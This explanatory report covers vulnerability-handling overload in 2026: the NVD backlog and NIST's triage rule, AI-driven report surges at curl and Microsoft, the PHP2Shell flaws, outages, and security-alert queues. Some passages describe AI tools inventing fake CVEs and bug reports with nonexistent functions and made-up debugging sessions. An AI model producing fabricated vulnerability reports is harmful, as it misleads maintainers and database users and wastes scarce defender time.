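### Work the analysts could have skipped

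Severity scoring and writing applicability statements took up an estimated 80% of enrichment time. The statements, which took longer than the scoring, list the affected products and versions in a form that scanning software can read. Analysts write them largely by hand, using a dictionary of product names that NIST maintains, and outsiders who want to add a name have to submit it by email. CISA began writing applicability statements for its own enrichment programme, Vulnrichment, in May 2024 but stopped that December, partly because they took so long.

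CISA's Vulnrichment data could have relieved the NVD of other work. But NIST's system could not show who had supplied a detail, and NIST did not want CISA's work to appear as its own, so it waited until March 2025 to use the data. The two agencies used the same contractor, and by the end of 2025 they had duplicated at least 21,000 enrichment tasks, which cost NIST about $200,000. NIST's managers also gave the analysts other jobs, such as answering users' emails.

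The inspector general recommended that NIST stop scoring most flaws that already had a score. By August 2025, nearly 80% of the organisations that submit CVEs included a score with them. To test how useful a second score was, the evaluators drew a random sample of 72 flaws and had two of their three cybersecurity specialists score each one independently. The two specialists agreed completely on only 8 (12%) of the 69 flaws they managed to analyse, and an AI model was about as inconsistent.

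The test was strict because the specialists had to produce the same "vector string", which records a choice for each of eight aspects of a flaw, such as whether an attacker needs a password. If two people agreed on each aspect 76% of the time, and the aspects were independent, they would agree on all eight only 12% of the time. Many of the mismatched strings may have led to similar scores. The test also compared the inspector general's staff with one another rather than with NIST's analysts, who, according to NIST, train for several months and have every score double-checked.

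The result can also support NIST's side, because if scores depend on who assigns them, flaws will be harder to rank with scores from hundreds of companies than with scores from a single team. NIST also argued that vendors might be biased when scoring flaws in their own products, but it gave the inspector general no evidence that they were.

NIST's lawyers also objected that the draft evaluation left out a US law requiring NIST to assign severity metrics to flaws in open-source software. The inspector general added the law to the final version but replied that it does not require NIST to calculate a score for every flaw. In its technical comments, NIST conceded that the duty "may not require independent, duplicative calculation", and it accepted all six recommendations.

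The inspector general estimates that cutting back on scoring would free about $800,000 over two years. Each year's saving would equal about 5% of the NVD's 2023 funding of roughly $7.6 million. The saving is worth having, but it is far too small to explain a backlog of 27,000.

### How much of the backlog AI caused

NIST's lawyers also faulted the evaluation for not mentioning that the contract lapsed just as AI was coming into wide use and people were finding many more flaws. They cited a 263% increase in CVE submissions between 2020 and 2025, a figure that also appears in NIST's April notice. The figure is probably a mistake. The catalogue gained more than 18,000 CVEs in 2020 and 48,150 in 2025, so the 2025 total was about 263% *of* the 2020 total, an increase of roughly 163%, or 21% a year. Neither document estimates how much of the growth came from AI.

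Comparing arrivals with two levels of capacity helps to separate the causes of the backlog. The lower level is the 3,500 records a month that the NVD averaged in 2025. The higher level is the 5,300 a month that the inspector general estimated a fully trained team with no other duties could process. The monthly arrival figures for 2026 are Google's counts of new CVEs.

| Period | New CVEs per month | Load ratio at 3,500 a month | Load ratio at 5,300 a month |
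|---|---|---|---|
| June to September 2024 | 2,950 | 0.84 | 0.56 |
| 2025 (average) | 4,010 | 1.15 | 0.76 |
| January 2026 | 5,045 | 1.44 | 0.95 |
| August 2026 | 10,740 | 3.07 | 2.03 |

In 2024 either level would have kept up with new records, so the backlog came from lost capacity. Whether lost capacity also explains the 2025 backlog depends on whether NIST could have reached 5,300 records a month by training people sooner and sparing them other work. Nobody has shown that it could, since it never enriched more than 5,000 in a month, but 5,000 a month would have been enough to shrink the backlog that year. By August 2026 no plausible improvement in management would have been enough, because a full team would have had to enrich each record in less than half the usual time.

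AI therefore had little to do with the first two years of the backlog. NIST was already about 21,000 records behind when 2025 began, and 27,000 were waiting at the end of the year. Suppose, for illustration, that AI tools found 5,000 of the flaws published in 2025. Without those flaws, about 22,000 records would still have been waiting if NIST had processed the same number.

The queue grew by about 6,000 records in the first three and a half months of 2026, as much as in the whole of 2025, and reached about 33,500 by 14 April. The inspector general had projected a little over 60,000 CVEs for 2026, or about 5,000 a month, which a full team might just have handled. The total passed 100,000 by mid-November. According to KIberblick, VulnCheck attributes most of the year's new CVEs to AI tools.

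Some of the new CVE records describe flaws that don't exist. Constantin (2026) reported in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* that the software security company JFrog examined 55 CVEs from a single code repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The fake records had still reached the NVD. Analysts must spend time checking records like these to keep them from misleading users.

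### The rule of April 2026

On 15 April 2026 NIST stopped trying to enrich every CVE. Harold Booth, a NIST computer scientist, told a conference that day that "our ability to keep up is just not there", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Drops NVD Enrichment for Pre-March 2026 Vulnerabilities* (2026). NIST now prioritizes flaws listed in CISA's KEV catalogue, flaws in software that the federal government uses, and flaws in "critical software". A 2021 executive order defines critical software to include programs that run with special privileges or control access to data.

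All other new CVEs still appear in the database, but under the label "Not Scheduled". Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular one, and analysts will add it to the queue if they have time. NIST has also stopped routinely scoring flaws that arrive with a score and re-analysing records after every small change.

For new records, this is a form of triage that reduces the work NIST has committed to and lets analysts spend more time on flaws that matter to many people. Jericho (2026), a longtime critic of the database, doubts in the blog post *NVD Gives Up* that NIST knows which software federal agencies use, because many agencies could not list it themselves. The KEV criterion is also narrow. CISA's catalogue held 1,559 flaws that week, while Flashpoint had recorded more than 7,000 that attackers had exploited.

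NIST treated the existing backlog differently, moving every unprocessed record that had entered the NVD before 1 March 2026 to "Not Scheduled", whatever software the flaw affected. Even a flaw recorded in February in a program that federal agencies use left the queue, although NIST said it might return to the older records as resources allowed. The effect shows in the figures Jericho copied from the NVD's dashboard on the day before the change and the day it took effect.

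| Status (old name / new name) | 14 April | 15 April |
|---|---|---|
| Awaiting Analysis / Awaiting Enrichment | 32,495 | 3,255 |
| Undergoing Analysis | 1,042 | 823 |
| Deferred / Not Scheduled | 94,546 | 123,755 |

Between 14 and 15 April, the number of records awaiting work fell by 29,240, or 90%, and the number in the category for postponed work rose by 29,209. Analysts had not enriched those records, so a company whose scanner needed the missing details still lacked them.

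The "Not Scheduled" figure then fell too, to 46,788 by 7 May. In a second post, *The NVD Shell Game & Schrödinger's Enriched Vulnerability*, Jericho (2026) asked where the missing 76,967 records had gone and compared the changes to a swindler's shell game. The records probably moved to "Modified After Enrichment", a category for records that analysts had once completed and that someone later changed. Jericho had left this category out of the comparison. NIST announced in its notice that it would move records deferred in 2025 there in batches, and three of the falls were of 18,800 to 20,000 records each, which is consistent with that. If this explanation is right, most of the 94,546 deferred records were never part of the backlog of unenriched flaws, and counting them as part of it would exaggerate the problem.

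Anyone following the backlog now has to track several labels. Someone who downloaded only the records marked "Awaiting Analysis" would see the queue shrink sharply in April. The NVD's data feed also still uses the old names, so a record labeled "Not Scheduled" on the website is labeled "Deferred" in the feed, according to NVD's *Vulnerability Status*.

### Exploited flaws and the one-day test

NIST said in its April notice that the backlog contained no flaws from the KEV catalogue because "we have always prioritized those for enrichment". The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General tested how quickly the NVD enriched 226 flaws that had entered the catalogue between February 2024 and December 2025 before NIST had analysed them. It found that 34%, about 77, were not enriched within one weekday.

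The two statements are compatible. An analyst can put a flaw at the front of the queue and still finish it late, and all the late ones may have been complete by April 2026. NIST had no deadline at the time. The inspector general later chose a limit of one weekday, on the grounds that federal agencies had two weeks to fix flaws in the catalogue. A record that took three days would fail this test but still leave an agency most of its two weeks. The evaluation does not give the length of the delays, so it is unclear how much they mattered. The 34% also excludes flaws that NIST had enriched before CISA listed them, so the share of all exploited flaws with late details was lower.

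Still, the result suggests that triage did not fully protect the most urgent work. In the simple priority queue described earlier, urgent items barely wait even when the team is overwhelmed. Here only about ten items a month were urgent, compared with thousands of ordinary ones, yet a third of the urgent items missed the benchmark. NIST has since adopted one business day as its own goal for these flaws.

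### Errors in the published figures

For part of this period, outsiders could not have calculated a reliable load ratio. From at least March to July 2025, the NVD's dashboard showed wrong numbers for the records analysts were working on and those that had recently arrived. At the end of 2025, NIST's latest public update on the backlog was more than nine months old, and NIST had set no new date for clearing the backlog. NIST says the dashboard has been accurate since the April 2026 changes.

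Delays are also hard to measure because they are counted from when a CVE record becomes public, and the recorded time can be wrong. MITRE, which maintains the CVE catalogue for CISA, has acknowledged wrong publication times in 87% of the recent records it issued itself (Gooding, 2026, *MITRE Acknowledges Inaccurate Publication Timestamps in 87% of Its Recent CVE Records*). It plans to retire the old system responsible in 2027. An error of a few hours would hardly affect a backlog that lasts for months, but it could change the result of a one-day test.

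### The database in late 2026

If NIST had kept its old policy and its 2025 pace, about 90,000 records would have been waiting for enrichment by mid-November 2026. That estimate adds the year's roughly 100,000 new CVEs to the 27,000 left over from 2025, then subtracts the roughly 36,500 that analysts would have enriched. Many of the waiting records would have covered flaws that few people need details about, so the estimate measures how much work NIST no longer attempts and doesn't measure the danger.

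Other figures confirm that the NVD now covers a small part of the catalogue. Poleg, in *Share of published vulnerabilities NVD has rated*, reports that the share of new CVEs with a severity score from the NVD itself fell from over 90% in early 2024 to about an eighth by July 2026. The number of records the NVD scored each month must have dropped by more than half, because the tripling of publications over that period would only have cut the share to about 30%. Poleg instead attributes the fall to the growth in publications and describes the NVD's output as roughly constant.

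The likely reason is a change in NIST policy. In June 2025, NIST began leaving out its own score when someone else had already supplied one, and it made this a formal rule in April 2026. An analyst can now fully enrich a record without giving it an NVD score, so Poleg's figure understates how many records the NVD still handles. Most records without an NVD score have one from whoever submitted them, but independent checks of those scores have become rare.

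NIST hopes that AI will restore some of the lost capacity. In August 2026, NIST's *Shaping the NVD for the Future* announced work on V-etalon, a tool that uses AI to help with enrichment. The agency scheduled a public session for 17 September on how an AI agent workflow was performing at the NVD (*ITL AI Webinar*, 2026). Such tools would have had to double the output of a full team to cope with August's arrivals under the old policy, and checking their work would take up some of the time they saved. In the inspector general's small test, an AI model scored flaws no more consistently than people did.

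NIST has also asked outsiders what the database should become. Its request for information contained 30 questions, with answers due by 13 October, according to Poireault (2026) in *NIST Seeks Public Input on AI-Ready NVD Modernization*. Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek replied in *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI*, proposing four structural changes to rebuild the whole CVE system, of which the NVD is one part.

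### Whether the backlog led to attacks

Nobody appears to have traced an attack to a late or missing NVD record. The U.S. Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General argues that the backlog makes critical flaws more likely to go unpatched, but cites no example. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the backlog was harmless, because investigators of a break-in through an unpatched flaw would have little reason to check whether a product name missing from the NVD had caused the company's scanner to miss the flaw.

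Many users could also get the details elsewhere, from CISA, the software's maker or a commercial database. The inspector general surveyed people who had signed an open letter to Congress in April 2024 complaining about the NVD, and 75% of those who answered relied on it less than before. The signatories aren't typical users, but their answers show that some people found substitutes, which meant extra work and expense for them. Thousands of companies may now spend time on a detail that one NVD analyst used to add for everyone. The database still had about 300,000 visitors a day in spring 2026.

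Researchers could use the contract lapse to look for more serious harm. Flaws that became public in January 2024 mostly received their details promptly, while those from March often waited months, for reasons unrelated to how dangerous they were. Researchers could compare how quickly companies patched the flaws in each group and how often attackers exploited them. If the backlog caused harm, the difference should be largest at companies whose scanners depended on the NVD. The useful period is short because CISA began publishing its own details in May.

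Researchers could also compare the 77 or so exploited flaws that had late records with the two-thirds that the NVD enriched on time. That comparison would be less reliable, because analysts may have been slowest with flaws that affect many products and versions, and those flaws also take companies longer to patch.

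## Overload among software maintainers and patching teams

The NVD only describes flaws. Maintainers have to confirm and fix them, and companies that use the software have to install the fixes. AI tools created far more of this work in 2026.

### Reports to curl

curl is a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet, with billions of installations. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, has documented its workload unusually well, including in an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026).

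In September 2025, curl received three or four security reports a week. A team of seven usually first replied within an hour, then took between a few hours and several days to assess each report, as Stenberg explained in *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025).

Some people also submitted false reports generated by AI tools. One example in the talk attributes a flaw to a function that doesn't exist and includes an invented debugging session. curl's bug bounty, which paid people for finding flaws, gave them a financial incentive to submit such reports, and the project ended it on 1 February 2026. According to Stenberg's weekly email of 12 February 2026, reports became less frequent at first, although a few false ones still arrived.

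Then the number of reports rose again, and this time most described real problems. In *ignore the slop* (2026), Stenberg wrote that false reports had practically disappeared since the spring, and that AI had played some part in all of the hundreds of reports from recent months. The table combines the 2025 figure with those in Stenberg's weekly emails of 11 April and 24 October 2026 and in a May post that Willison (2026) quotes.

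| Period | New reports | Average time between reports |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 3–4 a week | 42–56 hours |
| One week in April 2026 | 7 | 24 hours |
| May 2026 | More than one a day | Under 24 hours |
| Several days in October 2026 | About 10 a day | 2.4 hours |

The October figure may be a short peak. But if each report takes four hours of the team's time, the work rises from about 14 hours a week in 2025 to 280 hours at the October rate. That would fill the working week of all seven people, who also have to develop the software. In May, Stenberg wrote that he was working more than ever before, so much that his wife had become concerned. Overtime temporarily raises response capacity, so it can hide how close a project is to saturation.

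The rate of confirmed flaws also rose. curl's 14 October release fixed 22, and Stenberg explained in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026) that he had brought it forward by a few weeks because one was serious. Ten days after the release, the team had 13 more confirmed flaws to deal with.

### Why better reports take more work

A maintainer can close a false report once it is clear that the function it describes doesn't exist. A credible report takes longer, because the team has to check whether the flaw is real and agree on how severe it is. If it is real, they also have to find out which versions contain it, write a public advisory and fix the code. According to Stenberg, the fix is usually quick once the team has confirmed the problem.

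Suppose a project receives 20 reports a week, and each false one takes 15 minutes. If all 20 are false, the team spends five hours on them. If half are credible and take six hours each, the team spends 62.5 hours on the same number of reports, more than twelve times as long.

AI makes part of maintainers' work easier because bug reports now often include working code that triggers the fault, which people used to find difficult to write. But the reports are also hundreds of lines long and repetitive, so maintainers spend longer finding the main point.

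On 5 November, an AI scanning service run by Anthropic sent the curl project 45 claimed vulnerabilities, which Stenberg analysed in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026). The scan shows how much the apparent quality of reports depends on what counts as valid.

| Maintainers' verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Security flaw, low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

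Only 11% of the findings were security flaws, but 91% identified a real problem. The one completely wrong finding recommended a change that would have created the flaw it warned about. By 18 November, 11 of the 41 real problems were still waiting for a fix, and nobody had analysed another 23 ordinary bugs that came with the scan. The share of reports that turn out to be security flaws is therefore a poor guide to how much work the reports create.

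That share also depends on the maintainers' standards. curl had recently decided to reject more of the least serious claims, which lowers its count of vulnerabilities without changing its code. Still, a low share is not new. In June 2026 an engineer from the security company Trail of Bits, working with OpenAI, spent a week examining curl and listed 22 issues. When Stenberg wrote his weekly email of 12 June, the curl team had confirmed one of them as a vulnerability.

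Duplicate reports add to the load when several people run similar tools on the same code and find the same flaw. Fixes can also create more work. When curl announces a fix, researchers give it to their AI tools to look for similar mistakes or gaps in the repair, so a team that publishes fixes faster may receive follow-up reports sooner.

Finding possible flaws is now also much cheaper than checking them. Stenberg's talk quotes an example from Contrast Security, a security software company, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take an engineer 1,780 hours and cost about $128,000.

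### How curl tried to reduce the load

By October, curl's main maintainers felt "strained, overloaded and brought to the brink of what we can muster", as Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026). From 26 October, the project asked people to report flaws of low or medium severity in public. Only more serious flaws stay private until curl has fixed them. In recent years, the team could quickly classify more than 90% of reports as low or medium severity.

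The change doesn't reduce the work each report needs, but it lets more people share it. Anyone can now comment on whether a report describes a real vulnerability, through a process Stenberg set out in *Scrutinize our assessments* (2026). But attackers can also read about minor flaws before a fix is available. curl accepted a slightly higher risk from each minor flaw so that its maintainers could still deal with the serious ones.

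The curl project could not ignore minor flaws altogether. If it refused to give a real flaw a CVE number, someone else could assign one through the CVE system's appeals process. But the project can refuse reports about combinations of settings that no real application would use, which saves work for curl and for the companies that would otherwise have to respond to the CVE.

curl may not be typical, since it is one of the most closely examined pieces of software in the world. The fake CVEs that JFrog found show that other parts of the system still have to deal with invented flaws. Stenberg lists 27 other projects under pressure, including Firefox, Python and the Linux kernel. Dontje also reports that open-source projects are being flooded, while larger vendors can handle the pressure for now.

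### Microsoft's updates and the companies that install them

Microsoft averaged about 100 vulnerability advisories a month before June 2026, by Talos' count, then published 975 in September and 1,415 in October. *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that attackers had already exploited three of the September flaws and one of the October flaws. Talos published the October count of exploited flaws on the day Microsoft released the updates, so it excludes any that attackers began to exploit later.

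A 14-fold increase in advisories can require less than a 14-fold increase in patching, because Microsoft combines many fixes in a single update and a company may install 200 fixes as easily as 20. The work grows more where staff have to read each advisory, decide whether it is urgent or test several products separately. Hinton points out that cyber insurers often ask how quickly a company patches critical flaws. The October release had 85 critical flaws, which makes a promise to fix every one within a set time harder to keep.

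Some companies have bought extra capacity. Hendrix and Faler report that Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws found by Anthropic's Mythos model. Few organisations could afford this, and if many tried at once, they would compete for the same contractors.

Many known weaknesses stay open even after attackers have started using them. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports that the telecoms company Verizon found organisations had fully fixed 26% of the KEV flaws detected on their systems and were taking longer to fix them. Teams should put these flaws near the front of their queues. Still, "fully fixed" is a strict standard, because a company that has patched 99 of 100 affected computers has not fully fixed the flaw.

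*High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 found attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average in the third quarter of 2026. Garrity's longer median of 80 days covers a broader catalogue that includes many less serious flaws. If attackers can exploit a flaw in three days and a company takes 30 days to fix it, the company's exposure window is 27 days by Faghani's definition.

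Defenders who wait could have even less time to fix flaws. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can build working exploits from public clues about a flaw, which makes it harder to prepare a fix in secret. Researchers have traditionally given vendors about 90 days before publishing a flaw. According to Hinton, some now publish immediately, reasoning that if one AI can find the flaw, any AI can. Maintainers can then no longer spread the work over three months.

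### Why companies delay fixes

Slow patching can have causes other than overload. In a Linux Foundation survey of 308 people who work on software security, the most common reason for delaying fixes was the risk of breaking something (28%), followed by a lack of time (22%), according to OpenSSF's *The AI Security Gap Hiding in Software Maintenance* (2026). A team that postpones an update because it might stop a factory could have a low load ratio and still leave the flaw open for months.

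Lack of time and doubt about whether an update is safe are connected, since a team with more time could test the update. Of those surveyed, 83% worried about the extra maintenance from a high volume of updates, but only 44% felt prepared for it. Among organisations with a dedicated security team or role for AI threats, 43% fixed most new alerts right away, compared with 23% of the others. Organisations with such a team or role may also be richer or better run, so the difference does not prove that creating one speeds up fixes.

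The head of ActiveState, one of the survey's sponsors, wrote the OpenSSF summary, which suggests asking how much of a backlog exists because patching feels risky. A measure of overload would therefore need to record why each item is waiting. More staff would help with flaws that nobody has had time to examine, while better tests and an easy way to undo updates would help with patches that teams delay because they feel risky.

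### The PHP flaws of October 2026

In October, two flaws in PHP, a programming language used by about 70% of websites, created urgent work around the world. Under certain conditions, the flaws, together known as PHP2Shell, let an attacker run code on a server without a password. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains that in one of them, if a request reached PHP's memory limit at the wrong moment, PHP could leave half-finished data behind and later treat it as valid.

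The PHP flaws were more than ten years old, and researchers had found the underlying bugs in 2024. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that nobody fixed them then because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026 the security company Calif developed working exploits with help from AI and told the PHP Foundation.

*How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026), published a week before the release, explains that a small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles PHP's security reports, and that one of them has to read each report and try to reproduce it before the team reaches a verdict. The PHP Foundation said that a shortage of specialists and a habit of deciding by consensus had slowed work on one of the flaws for months, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026).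 Limited capacity delayed a fix, but the decision in 2024 to leave the bugs alone was a triage mistake, which a load ratio would not have revealed.

The foundation spent months arranging for the largest web hosting companies to receive fixes before the public. On 20 October PHP announced that it would release updates for two critical flaws the next day, but might do so sooner if details leaked (Redmond, 2026, *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*). The makers of Drupal, a widely used website system built on PHP, told all site owners to set aside time for the update (*Critical PHP update on Wednesday, October 21, 2026 (14:00 UTC)*, 2026). Identifiers for the flaws did leak, and PHP brought the release forward.

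InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that many operators first had to find out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the right package and how to check that it had installed. *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) describes warnings filling the news and social media while organisations worldwide rushed to respond. The work also went well beyond websites. By 26 October, Cisco had identified several affected products and was still checking others, and Oracle was adding to its own list.

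Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, before the patches came out, and widespread activity followed soon after their release, according to Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*. Few attempts are known to have succeeded, though a researcher saw attackers take control of decoy servers. CISA added both flaws to its catalogue on 26 October and gave federal agencies until that Thursday to act. Palo Alto Networks withdrew a report that linked the flaws to a break-in at a European government agency, according to Alspach (2026), in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation*. By then nobody had reported mass exploitation. Sanabria, a security analyst, knew of no breaches from the flaws and found that the publicly available exploits did not work.

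The rush may have prevented a disaster, or the flaws may have been too hard to exploit for the delay to matter much. Whittaker credits both the early fixes at large hosts and luck. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many servers stayed unpatched and how many skilled attackers tried to break into them. A consultant told Alspach that large companies with security teams could patch immediately, while smaller businesses were likely to suffer most.

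PHP2Shell barely changed the count of flaws, adding two entries to a list of more than 100,000 CVEs, but it may have created more work in one day than thousands of the others combined. A measure of load would have shown the emergency, although a rise in load alone wouldn't have shown whether attackers were succeeding.

The work continued after October. PHP later fixed seven more critical flaws, one of which came from an incomplete repair of PHP2Shell, according to Arghire's *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (2026). On 23 November, Arghire's *phpAfterShell Vulnerability Revives PHP2Shell's Attack Path* (2026) reported another flaw that reopened the original attack route. Anyone who thought the first update had fixed PHP2Shell had to patch again.

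### Did hurried patches cause the November outages?

Nine large organisations had technical failures between 12 and 17 November 2026. Senator Mark Warner said there was good reason to believe the failures were unintended results of making systems safer. Bank executives and the NSA also told Congress that the outages were related to fixing flaws, according to *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), which collected the explanations available at the time. The table also draws on *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026) and *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (ABC News, 2026).

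| Organisation | Reported cause | Link to fixing a security flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | Hidden defect in a network fix that began rolling out in the summer | Unknown |
| Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | New network equipment flooded an older system | None reported |
| Workday | Recovery system wrote to live databases | None reported |
| Anthropic | No details | Unknown |
| United Airlines | No details | Unknown |
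| JPMorgan Chase | Software bug in its own hardware systems | Unknown |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Patch for the October PHP flaws | Yes |
| Apple | Internal update | Unknown |
| Marriott | Technical problem with sign-ins | Unknown |

Only the NSA case has been explicitly linked to patching. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that PHP patching had caused some systems not to restart as expected, including at the NSA. Even there, the evidence doesn't establish that haste caused the failure. It came 27 days after PHP released its first fixes, and the agency described the work as scheduled routine maintenance.

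The FAA outage, which stopped flights across the US for more than four hours, began during work to replace old copper cables with fibre. The Workday failure also has a reported cause unrelated to patching. There is too little information to tell whether the other six were related to patching. Microsoft said that AI agents did not cause its outage but didn't immediately explain what the original network fix was for.

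Large outages also occur by chance, and journalists pay more attention to the next one when several have just happened, so the timing may look more suspicious than it is. In *‘The whole internet screams at once’*, Gioino (2026) reports that the head of research at Downdetector, a site where people report service problems, saw "a bit of a coincidence" and a falling trend. The 6.4 million US reports Downdetector received that week reflect how many people each failure affected, not how many systems failed.

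A better test would compare emergency patches with routine updates at the same companies. If hurried patching causes outages, emergency patches should fail more often than routine updates, and failures should increase when teams have more patches waiting. Without records to make this comparison, the claim that overload caused the November outages is plausible but unproven.

Broken patches could put an overloaded team further behind. Staff have to restore the system, remove the patch, correct it and install it again, while the original flaw remains unfixed. Publicity about outages may also make other companies more cautious about installing patches, which would lengthen their backlogs. A count of attacks would not include these outages, the extra work or the delays.

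### Signs that the surge may ease

Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs by 9 November that the surge in AI-prompted patches had peaked, according to a headline in The Register that Hendrix and Faler quote. His view is useful evidence because he sees the work that reaches the Linux kernel, one of the largest open-source projects, though other projects may be at a different stage. But five days later, The Express reported that Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, expected a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months.

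Talos expects the number of flaws discovered to level off and then decline, because AI is mostly finding familiar kinds of flaw in old code. Its researchers compare this with format string flaws, which let attackers misuse the instructions a program uses to format text. People recognised these as a new class in 2000, and discoveries rose until 2005 and then fell. In Faghani's model, too, faster discovery causes a temporary surge, which subsides as the stock of hidden flaws runs down.

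curl offers some support. Stenberg notes that new findings tend to be less serious, and Anthropic's tool rated 44 of its 45 November findings as low severity. The serious flaws in curl may be running out. But in October Stenberg expected no decrease in reports for several months, and minor flaws still take time to assess.

New code may also keep adding flaws that need fixing. In the Linux Foundation survey, 58% of respondents said they were releasing code faster than security review could keep up, and 60% said AI coding tools had increased the number of outside components their software depends on. The repeated PHP repairs show that fixes can introduce new flaws or leave existing ones in place.

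Even if arrivals have peaked, backlogs will keep growing at any project whose load ratio is still above 1, so people could see the event count fall and wrongly conclude that the trouble is over.

### How much capacity AI adds

AI can also help responders. Maintainers of curl use AI tools to analyse its code and review changes, and many AI-written reports include a proposed fix. In the November scan, some of these fixes were almost exactly what was needed, but more often a maintainer had to study the problem and write the repair. Justin Cappos, a computer scientist at New York University, told Grantham-Philips and colleagues that AI was better at exploiting bugs than at fixing them.

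Better AI-written fixes would save curl's maintainers only part of their work, because assessing a report takes longer than fixing the problem. If, for example, a report takes six hours to assess and one hour to fix, a tool that wrote perfect fixes would save at most one hour in seven, or about 14%. A tool that reliably separated vulnerabilities from ordinary bugs could save much more, but Stenberg considers AI weak at this judgment, as people often are. The balance between assessing and fixing may differ at PHP, where work on a single flaw took months.

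AI-written fixes can also move the backlog from one group of maintainers to another. In the autumn, curl received many more proposed code changes made with AI, and Stenberg suspected that some contributors did not understand what they were submitting. Someone still had to review every change, so the project limited each contributor to two open proposals.

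## Queues for security alerts, incidents and abuse reports

A security operations centre (SOC) watches an organisation's computers and networks for attacks that patching did not prevent. A typical centre has about ten full-time staff and runs day and night, according to the *SANS SOC Survey 2025* (Crowley, 2025), an industry survey by the security training organisation SANS.

### From alert to incident

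Security software raises an alert when it detects something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country. Automatic rules handle some alerts, and the rest wait for an analyst, who decides which ones need a full investigation. Most alerts have an innocent explanation. The few without one become incidents, and a smaller group of responders contains the attack, for example by disconnecting a computer, and repairs the damage. When too many alerts arrive, analysts may leave some unread, spend less time on each one or switch off the detection rules that produce them.

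Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers*, measured the flow of alerts at a supercomputing centre in Illinois with a nine-person security operations centre (SOC). Between December 2020 and July 2022, its network monitor raised about 25,000 alerts a day. An automatic system handled 45% of them, which left nearly 13,800. If all nine had worked eight hours every day on nothing else, they would have had 19 seconds for each remaining alert.

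About half of the alerts were correct but harmless, such as a warning about old software that the organisation had chosen to keep. Another 27% came from failed attacks, and the researchers could not explain 24%. Only 1,114 alerts, or 0.01%, came from successful attacks, and one break-in in November 2021 apparently produced 1,101 of them. The attacker got in at 3:42 a.m. through a database account with no password. The first alert came two minutes later, when the compromised server began scanning other computers, but no analyst acted until 7:11 a.m.

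A team that skipped a quarter of its alerts at random would still have seen hundreds from this break-in, but it could easily have missed an attack that raised only one. Even a team that read every network alert could not have found four of the 11 successful attacks in the study period that way. Capacity also varied with the time of day. More attacks began outside working hours than during them, but analysts discovered most attacks during working hours, especially between 8 and 10 a.m. A load ratio averaged over 24 hours would not show the shortage at night.

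The alert count depends on how the software groups events. The monitor combined many connections from one scan into a single alert. When the researchers separated the connections by target, 14.4 million alerts became 49.5 million, although the attacks were the same. Yang and colleagues caution that a research centre's open network may not resemble a company's.

### How many alerts nobody investigates

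Daily alert volumes differ by orders of magnitude between centres, and *From Hype to ROI* (2026) notes that no standard benchmark exists. Three surveys from 2026 give a rough idea of how many alerts analysts don't address. Kohgadai (2026) presents the first, commissioned by Prophet Security, in *State of AI in the SOC 2026*. CIO Dive reports on the second, which the Ponemon Institute ran for Crogl, and TechIntelPro's *Vectra AI 2026 Report Reveals Persistent Gap* (2026) covers the third, by Vectra AI. Prophet Security, Crogl and Vectra AI all sell AI security products, so they benefit if buyers think analysts are overwhelmed.

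| Survey | Respondents | Alerts per day | Share not investigated or addressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohgadai (Prophet Security) | 250 | About 100 (median), nearly 1,000 (mean) | 28% (mean), 22% (median) |
| CIO Dive (Crogl) | 649 | 4,330 | 63% |
| TechIntelPro (Vectra AI) | 1,450 | 2,992 | 63% |

Respondents probably mean different things by "investigate". In the Crogl survey, seven people handle the alerts, according to TechSpective's *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (2026). They investigate about 1,600 a day, which leaves roughly two minutes per alert if everyone works eight hours. In the Prophet Security survey, a thorough investigation takes 75 minutes on average. At that pace, seven people could complete only about 45 a day. Investigating 4,500 alerts a day at ten minutes per alert would take nearly 94 analysts, according to SANS Institute's *AI-Human Collaboration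 in Modern SOCs* (2026).

Analysts may still be behind even when the number of alerts falls. In the Vectra AI survey, the daily average fell 22% from the previous year's 3,832, but most alerts still went unaddressed.

In the Prophet Security survey, 60% of respondents said an alert they had ignored or never investigated later proved serious, meaning it put customer data at risk or threatened to disrupt systems or business. Expert Insights' *Security Teams Ignore Nearly A Third Of Alerts* (2026) notes that the figures are self-reported. The figures also don't show how often a faster response would have prevented damage.

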